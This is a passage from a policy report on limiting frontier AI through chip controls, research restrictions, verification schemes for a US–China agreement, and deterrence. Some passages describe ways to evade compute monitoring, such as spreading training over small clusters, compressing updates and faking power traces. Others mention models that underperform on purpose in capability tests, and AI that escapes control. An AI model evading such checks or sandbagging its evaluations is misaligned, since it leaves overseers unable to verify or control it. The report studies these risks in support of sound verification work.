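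Gundlach and colleagues get a lower figure from experiments. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved very little. The transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data saved the most, and both help more as training runs grow. They extrapolate to the large training runs of 2023 and estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving over about a decade may have been only 20-fold. The weakness of this work is that the largest experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times less than the large runs it describes.

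For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

| Source | Annual fall | What it covers | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Pretraining of small models | 10.2 |
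| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Selected improvements to pretraining | 6.2 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | Pretraining | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training | 2.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 20-fold | Matching a capability that already exists | 1.5 |

An isolated group with few chips may progress about twofold a year, while a lab that can copy the leaders' methods and outputs may progress much faster than threefold a year. Chip controls have to work against labs that copy, so a government that assumes threefold progress probably overestimates how much time it has.

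### Other ways around chip limits

Distillation from stronger models is one reason followers can catch up quickly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

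These accusations don't show how much the companies' models gained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce a follower's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small models also retain less of what they copy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

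Chip controls do little against distillation, because the leader has already done the most expensive training on its own chips. The leader can make distillation harder by checking its customers or keeping its best models in-house. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic restricted users from changing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. These local measures need no agreement with China.

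A lab that publishes a model's weights saves everyone else the cost of training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. To control a model like this, governments would have to restrict the chips that run it as well as those that train it.

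Developers can also use more compute each time a model runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A threshold based on training FLOP does not count the compute used for this reasoning. But long reasoning still requires chips, and Barnett notes that if a dangerous task needs enough reasoning, only large clusters could perform it. Heavier use of compute at run time therefore weakens FLOP thresholds more than export controls.

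Finally, a developer could spread a training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. On the assumptions used earlier, performing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 H100s, or 500 clusters of sixteen, even if communication between clusters caused no slowdown. After 4.2 years of threefold progress, five clusters would be enough, and five sites are much easier to hide than 500. Spreading chips out makes cheating harder to detect, but it doesn't make chips easier to obtain. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise that traffic.

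### When AI does the research

Algorithmic progress comes mostly from research and engineering that AI could take over. If AI tripled the speed of this work, the compute needed for training would fall 27-fold a year instead of threefold, and the 4.2 years in the example would shrink to 1.4.

The effect of chip limits on algorithmic research depends on how much compute that research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a larger effect. The most valuable changes may look modest in small experiments, so researchers with few chips could overlook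 them. Both could be right, because the half that could be developed with eight H100s may account for much less than half of the compute savings.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much depends on this. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms and *T* the training compute. Economists would usually model capability as *A* × *T*, so it can keep rising as long as AI keeps improving the algorithms. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

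capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In that case, capability stops at *T*² if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become, so a cap on compute would eventually halt recursive self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that reality is partly like this, but not to what extent. Data could be another constraint, although in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects data shortages to slow the process without stopping it.

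### Who gains from cheaper training

More efficient training also helps those with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone achieve more with the same budget, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. They are therefore likely to discover dangerous capabilities first, and can warn others and build defences before those capabilities spread.

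The decay formula gives a rough idea of how long they would have. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both use the same algorithms, the follower can match the leader's present model in 2.1 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or in one year if they become ten times as efficient. The follower would need less time if its compute grew or it copied the leader. Meanwhile, the leader would keep improving its models, and the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods may also spread slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability can differ up to 61-fold because of technology specific to each developer.

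This is encouraging for export controls that aim to keep a rival behind, since cheaper training does not by itself close the gap. It is less encouraging for anyone trying to prevent superintelligence, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, the leader will be the first to create the danger. Pilz and colleagues accept that some capabilities may be inherently uncontrollable or greatly favour attackers, and they urge governments to respond to those early.

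A worldwide halt has the opposite problem. It stops the leaders from advancing, but if research continues, more and more actors become able to build what the halt forbids. The first would be other states, which can join the agreement. Later they could include companies, university groups and criminals, which a treaty between states doesn't bind directly. Each government would have to police them at home, and perhaps eventually monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

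Cheaper training therefore shortens the time that both local and global limits stay effective, but a global agreement could also slow the research that makes training cheaper. The United States could restrict such research at home, but a method published in Beijing would still make chips everywhere more useful. Waiting is risky because algorithmic progress is, in Barnett's view, almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments can sometimes find chips that have spread.

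### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification, and allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that if governments limit only compute, AI will keep improving through better algorithms.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 mechanisms that could give governments confidence that others were complying. They include the following:

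- *Secret projects:* rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and inspections at short notice.
- *Known AI companies:* resident auditors, and AI that reviews code and reports only suspected violations to human inspectors.
- *Monitored chips:* checks that training runs don't use new methods, and that nobody is using existing models for banned research.
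- *Proliferation:* better security for unpublished methods and for models able to do AI research.

Some of these mechanisms have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, though none ever has. Other mechanisms, especially checks on how chips are used, need much more development.

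Checking is easier because few people can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher also expects a legal ban to deter many of them, and informally estimates that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the example would become 42 to 420 years. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, but even a much smaller slowdown would keep a threshold useful for years longer.

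The hardest problem is a secret data centre. Eight H100s are enough for many experiments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Reviewing the code on large monitored clusters would at least stop a secret project from using its discoveries there. AI makes the problem worse, because a project with AI that can do research well needs chips but few human experts, who might reveal it. Although monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, the systems are easy to copy and hard to detect. This is a strong reason to agree on restrictions before AI can do most of the research by itself.

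The main objection is that these restrictions threaten scientific freedom. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. American law already restricts the publication of nuclear weapons designs, but AI methods have much wider uses. A more efficient way to train a model of proteins might also work for a language model, so a regulator could end up reviewing a lot of ordinary biology. Better data creates a similar problem because, as Scher admits, improvements to it may be hard to define in an agreement.

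The strength of the objection depends on which research governments ban, and Scher deliberately leaves that open. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important advances need a lot of compute, limits on chips would already slow research, and the ban could be fairly narrow. If small experiments are usually enough, governments would have to choose between a broad ban and a threshold that soon becomes obsolete.

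## What a global agreement would require and how cheating would be detected

Two groups have written detailed plans for a worldwide agreement. MIRI's draft, from November 2025, would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let development continue at a slower pace set jointly by the United States and China. Both groups assume that each government will suspect the other of cheating, so they devote much of their effort to ways of checking compliance.

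### A halt or a slower pace

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the ban that low because nobody knows how much training compute would make a model dangerous. Some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, took more than that to train (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1). People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

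Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

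| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Size of training runs | Capability of new models |
| Chips | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be at a monitored site | Nearly all in data centres that both countries audit |
| Who decides | A US–China council | Both governments set the ceiling, and each regulates its own companies |
| Research on better algorithms | Mostly banned | Slowed, and published |
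| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if safety research takes longer |

A limit on FLOP is easier to check than a ceiling on capability. Inspectors can work out the largest possible training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran. To learn how capable a model is, someone has to test it, and a model may underperform on purpose or improve sharply when users give it new tools. But the governments' main concern is capability, and the same amount of FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

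### Counting and finding chips

New chips are relatively easy to control because only a few factories can make them. Both countries could station auditors at those factories and let the factories ship only to licensed customers, which would require permission more than technology.

Existing chips are harder to find. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators could trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. MIRI's draft adds compulsory reporting, power-consumption data, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

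Scher and colleagues argue that governments would need to track down old chips, even though new ones will soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster that can train a dangerous model is still dangerous however many chips the rest of the world buys. They also reject voluntary registration, since each government would suspect the other of holding some chips back.

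Governments can do some of the searching for secret training runs and data centres without the other side's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect them. Some are "national technical means", which need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellites are the classic example from arms control.

| Task | What governments could do now | What needs development |
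|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Audit factories and deliveries | Identifiers and location checks that owners can't defeat |
| Find existing chips | Trace sales, power use and large buildings | A reliable way to find small clusters |
| Inspect sites | Station inspectors there permanently | Inspections that don't expose trade or military secrets |
| Tell training from running a model | Remove fast connections between racks of chips | Equipment that records and repeats samples of the work |
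| Find secret projects | Use spies, satellites, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | AI auditors that both sides trust, and possibly lie detectors |

The UN's science advisers were fairly optimistic about verification in a brief (UN, 2025). They listed several things that inspectors could check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

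### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, sixteen perform 8 × 10¹⁵. The time they need to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to start, is

10²² / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds

or about two weeks. They need a hundred times as long, about four years, to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft bans.

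The cluster limit supports the ban much better than it supports the monitoring rule. The owner of a legal cluster could secretly complete about 25 training runs of 10²² FLOP in a year, but a banned run would take most of the chips' useful life.

But the owner could link several clusters. Four of them, which would have cost about $2 million in 2025, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if the links caused no delay. Less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use, could halve that time. Such a run would be smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, so the breach would not be a catastrophe today. It could become one if better algorithms made it possible to train something dangerous with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the draft also restricts research. A limit of four chips would give more protection, but inspectors would then have to deal with many more universities and small companies.

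### Telling training from running a model

Inspectors at a monitored site can see the chips but still need to know what the chips are being used for. Both designs allow people to run approved models, and people could use the same chips to train forbidden ones.

Training a model and running it differ in how much data the chips exchange. Thousands of chips training a model together repeatedly send one another large updates to its weights, while each rack of chips running a finished model mostly takes in and sends out text. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests removing the fast network between racks and limiting the speed of the slower one. At 10 megabytes a second, an update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, to leave a rack. Normal training sends an update every few seconds.

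This would slow training but not prevent it. Developers have already trained a model with 72 billion weights by compressing updates 146-fold and sending them only once every 30 steps. With a trillion weights and the same speed limit, each rack might spend about 50 minutes sending data for every five minutes of computing, so training would take roughly ten times as long. Nobody knows how well the method would work across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre.

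A more thorough approach is to record all the data entering or leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford proposal from April 2026, would put a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors later check a random sample of it against the hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a second check, in which isolated computers repeat a sample of the work. If the results differ, the operator was not running the program it had declared.

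Random sampling lets inspectors check for cheating without repeating every computation. If they repeat one in every thousand, an operator who falsifies 1,000 computations has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That chance falls below 1% at 5,000 falsified computations, and a large secret training run would require far more.

The main difficulty is deciding who owns the computers that do the checking. Inspectors who owned them might use them to steal secrets, while an operator who owned them might fake the results. Physical isolation could perhaps limit leaks to about a thousand bits a second, so stealing a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years. A better algorithm could still leak, because it may take only a page to describe. Cryptography can in principle prove that the operator ran an approved program without revealing the data, but in one informal test with tiny models,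 the proof took over a million times as long as the computation.

Simpler evidence, such as a chip's power consumption, is easy to fake. One experimenter asked an AI to train a model so that a graph of the chip's power consumption would trace the outline of a reclining man, and it did a decent job. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would not catch a determined cheater either. It concedes that any system for checking how chips are used depends on first knowing where they all are.

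The equipment is not ready. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says small demonstrations of the cable recorders are still being planned. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a growing field with pilot projects, though Amodo develops this technology and has an interest in its success. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. The AI Futures Project thinks the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add no more than about 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Until such equipment works, MIRI's draft would rely on inspectors with permanent physical access to the chips.

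### How large a secret project could be

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander applies the remaining 1.5% to each country separately, so China could hide 1.5% of its own chips. The group's other estimates are shares of the world's total, which it expects to reach about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's compute |
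|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of all chips | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 1.5% of China's chips, if China has a tenth of the total | 300,000 | 0.15% |
| What China could divert (80% range) | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| What China could divert (median) | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Secret project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The range for diversion covers what China could acquire without giving a competent American government unambiguous evidence of cheating. The modelling assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. The median of 1.5 million doesn't account for the chance that the United States later discovers the project. The AI Futures Project says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

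The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* implies there were about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. If the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 500 million by the start of 2029. In that case, 500,000 hidden chips would be 0.1% of the total.

Chip smuggling is a reason to doubt that investigators would find nearly everything. If the true number smuggled into China is near the top of Epoch AI's range, China could declare only the number at the bottom and hide the other 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the AI Futures Project's median. The United States might then be unable to prove that the hidden chips exist. But these chips were smuggled when there were no inspectors in Chinese data centres, and many of them will be worn out by 2029.

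A secret project with 500,000 H100s would be much more dangerous under a halt than under a slowdown. If all the chips could work together at the speed assumed above, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over an hour and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days. The project could soon train the world's most capable AI under a halt, while under Plan A it would have to compete with legal projects that have hundreds of times as much compute. MIRI's draft would therefore need a much more thorough search for hidden chips, or a way to find the project soon after it started.

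### How long a secret project would need

Alexander says a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. That timeline depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

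About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so a project with 500,000 has 1/200 as much research compute. If each tenfold reduction multiplies the time by six, its research takes

6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

times as long. Work that would take the unrestricted industry six months would take the secret project about 31 years. At the ends of the 80% range, it would take about 9 or 60 years.

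This assumes that the project makes every discovery itself. The table shows what happens if some of the algorithms it needs leak from legal labs, using the best guess of six. The calculation is simple and leaves out much of the AI Futures Project's own model.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Nothing leaks | Half of the progress leaks | 90% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 31 years | 15 years | 3 years |
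| 1.5 million | 13 years | 7 years | 1.3 years |

Leaked research can speed up a secret project more than extra chips can. Tripling the project's hidden chips cuts the time it needs by a little over half, while getting 90% of the necessary progress from leaks cuts it to a tenth. The claimed decade is plausible if legal labs make few important discoveries or keep them secret, but much less certain if a secret project can wait for others to solve the hardest problems.

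Leaks to secret projects are an especially awkward problem for Plan A, which would have legal labs publish how they train their models so that the public and rival companies can spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. To deal with this, the plan would let legal AI improve mainly by adding chips, which a secret project can't copy, while regulators hold back better algorithms. Publication should also discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, because competitors would get them for free. But Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, according to a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project.

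Stolen weights would help a secret project even more, because the project could skip training the model. In the scenario, governments resume training larger models in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent theft. The authors say development should otherwise stay paused. They also expect better auditing and lie detectors to expose secret projects eventually. A commenter in the same discussion puts the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%. Even if that is right, there is a substantial chance that they would miss it.

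### Concentrated power and surveillance

An agreement that lets governments find every large group of chips would also give them power they could abuse. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and turn against people.

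Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. To limit misuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that a race to build superintelligence is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of it. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but if it is decades away, the agreement would give governments these powers without preventing a comparable danger.

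Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which of these worlds we live in. He criticises opponents of Plan A for ignoring how much power superintelligence itself would concentrate. He likes that the plan might let a few governments shut down advanced computing for everyone, including themselves. That power is less open to abuse than the power to cut off only one's enemies. He suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

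Inspections would become more intrusive if they had to cover smaller clusters. If the threshold were sixteen H100s, which cost about as much as a house, inspectors would mainly visit companies and universities. If training came to need so little computing power that a few graphics cards were dangerous, they would have to inspect homes. Restrictions on research would affect individual scientists from the start.

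Shared control also protects some people better than others. If the United States and China must both approve a decision, neither can easily use the agreement against the other. But they could still agree on something that harms a third country, and each could misuse the system against its own citizens without the other objecting. Independent courts and published inspection reports would help in the United States, but they are a much weaker safeguard in China.

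### Lost benefits

Under MIRI's draft, the world would forgo the medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that more capable AI could bring. It would keep the benefits of current AI, which businesses are still learning to use, and of new systems for narrow purposes.

Plan A aims to keep most of the benefits of much more capable AI. In its scenario, the economy grows by around 85% a year in the early 2030s, and the government pays every American a rapidly rising dividend. Many critics find these forecasts far too optimistic. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but argues that the case for the plan does not depend on such rapid growth.

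Delay can also lead to deaths if AI would have prevented other disasters. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and expects these dangers to add up over the years while safety research lowers the risk from AI. At some point, waiting longer would do more harm than good. Alexander thinks this point is decades away rather than centuries. Someone who expects safety research to be slow would put it later.

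### If the deal breaks down

Arms agreements often end before the dangers they address do. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect. The START treaties lasted much longer, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

An AI agreement could collapse quickly if its members kept their chips. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and chip factories would be safer in this respect, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They would keep the chips so that people can still use AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

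Plan A makes this problem worse because the world would have far more chips by the time the deal failed. The researcher Tom Davidson compares them to dry tinder. Companies would be using most of them for permitted work, but could switch them to AI research once the rules ended. Plan A would let each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal ended. To make this less likely to cause a war, it would put some of those centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters accepting that.

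A commenter in a discussion with the AI Futures Project proposed dismantling the supply chain instead. Governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, the advanced factories and the machines needed to rebuild them. The commenter estimates that it would then take 10 to 20 years to train frontier AI again, which would leave time to revive the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worries that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country a much greater advantage if hardly anyone else had any.

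### Whether a halt is safer

Plan A requires governments to build AI that rivals the best human experts before they know how to align superintelligence. It would keep these systems in guarded data centres, use other AIs to monitor them and pay people to test the defences. The hope is that billions of AIs working as researchers could then make progress that would take people much longer. Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

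MIRI's Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and to press ahead when they should stop. He would prefer a full halt. Plan A treats that as a serious option but argues it would be harder to achieve and less stable, because countries would receive fewer benefits in return for their restraint.

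Regulators would also have more to do under a slowdown than under a halt. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the supply chain imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its models smarter. By the time overworked officials in Washington have raised it with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Under a halt, officials would have fewer new models to argue about, but they would still have to police research.

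One intermediate design, suggested by a participant in the discussion, would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips. The participant thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would produce less economic growth than Plan A, but fewer chips would be available for a race if the deal failed.

A halt seems safer if governments can sustain it, because it does not depend on controlling AI that may be as clever as its overseers. A slower pace is safer if a halt would soon collapse, or if expert-level AI can help solve alignment. Governments would not have to choose between the two before signing, because Plan A also starts with a pause and the early steps are much the same. They could count the chips, test the equipment and decide later whether to raise the limit.

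### How many states must join at the start

Both designs begin with the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and most of the compute. The two governments could agree on the limits and start inspecting each other, but they would need other countries to carry out the whole plan, because many of the factories, machines and data centres are elsewhere.

Taiwan would have to admit auditors to TSMC's factories. Securing this kind of cooperation would be harder than Alexander suggests when he describes the countries in the chip supply chain as client states on "very short leashes". Taiwan has good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors, since Beijing claims its territory, so the inspectors might have to be Americans or come from a neutral body that Beijing also trusts. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan kept supplying factories outside the deal, some chips could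 go uncounted. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia, would also need to let inspectors in.

A workable agreement could therefore start with two countries making the decisions and perhaps half a dozen others cooperating on chips. Plan A would offer later members data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but little say in the rules. Scher and colleagues would expand their council to states with significant power or leverage over AI, and think most other governments would join once the United States and China had. If Scher and colleagues are right about how soon the next developer could catch up, the founders would have a couple of years to bring in everyone able to build superintelligence.

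## Enforcement against states that refuse: sanctions, sabotage and deterrence

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit AI, another country able to build superintelligence might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think offers of security and access to AI infrastructure would persuade many reluctant governments, but their draft agreement also lets members use force against a country that persists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could restrain rival powers even without an agreement.

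### From sanctions to military action

Under MIRI's draft, a government that suspects another member of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. That article also covers countries that never joined or have left. It allows the following measures, roughly in order of severity:

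1. Trade restrictions, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans.
2. An appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. Cyber operations against the project, or seizure of its chips.
4. Military action to disable or destroy the chips.

A government could take the last two steps only with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or about to start. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the government would have to try milder measures first except in an emergency. It would have to limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and could not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. It would publish a statement explaining what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

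These conditions depend on the council to enforce them. A member could act on its own judgement, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the council would decide unanimously, it could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's consent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often don't mention the use of force. They prefer to spell it out because a clear threat deters better, especially when a leader wrongly believes that a reckless project would benefit the country. Yudkowsky was equally explicit in *TIME* in 2023, writing that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

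The precedents are mostly attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq faced inspections after the 1991 Gulf War and a bombing campaign in 1998. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite sanctions, and nobody has bombed it. Force may therefore work against a country with few chips and no nuclear weapons, but these cases give little reason to expect anyone to use it against a nuclear power.

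### The legal difficulty

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that states may have to defend themselves against superintelligence before an attack occurs.

Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may appear later. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

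A treaty cannot fully solve this problem. Its members can consent in advance to certain measures against themselves, but they cannot consent for a country that refused to sign, and the UN Charter takes precedence over conflicting treaties. Article XII therefore has its weakest legal basis against the countries where enforcement is most needed. The Security Council could authorise action against them, and if the United States and China both supported it, only Britain, France and Russia could still veto it. Sanctions raise fewer legal problems because a government may usually refuse to trade.

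### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The alternative proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it would endanger them too.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming and can disable it.
3. They would rather disable it than accept either outcome.
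4. A state that expects this will not make the attempt.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, a form of deterrence by punishment in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that critics are wrong to hold MAIM to nuclear standards, because it doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

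MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, assuming the United States leads and China tries to stop it. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
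| China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but the argument is fragile even with more optimistic ones, because if each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 50%.

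### Detecting a rival's project

To use MAIM, a government has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because it can also come from better algorithms or data. Senior American officials admitted that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025.

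Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and later find that China had become dominant. Each side might also strike first because it expected the other to do so. Spying could add to the tension, since a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one trying to steal it.

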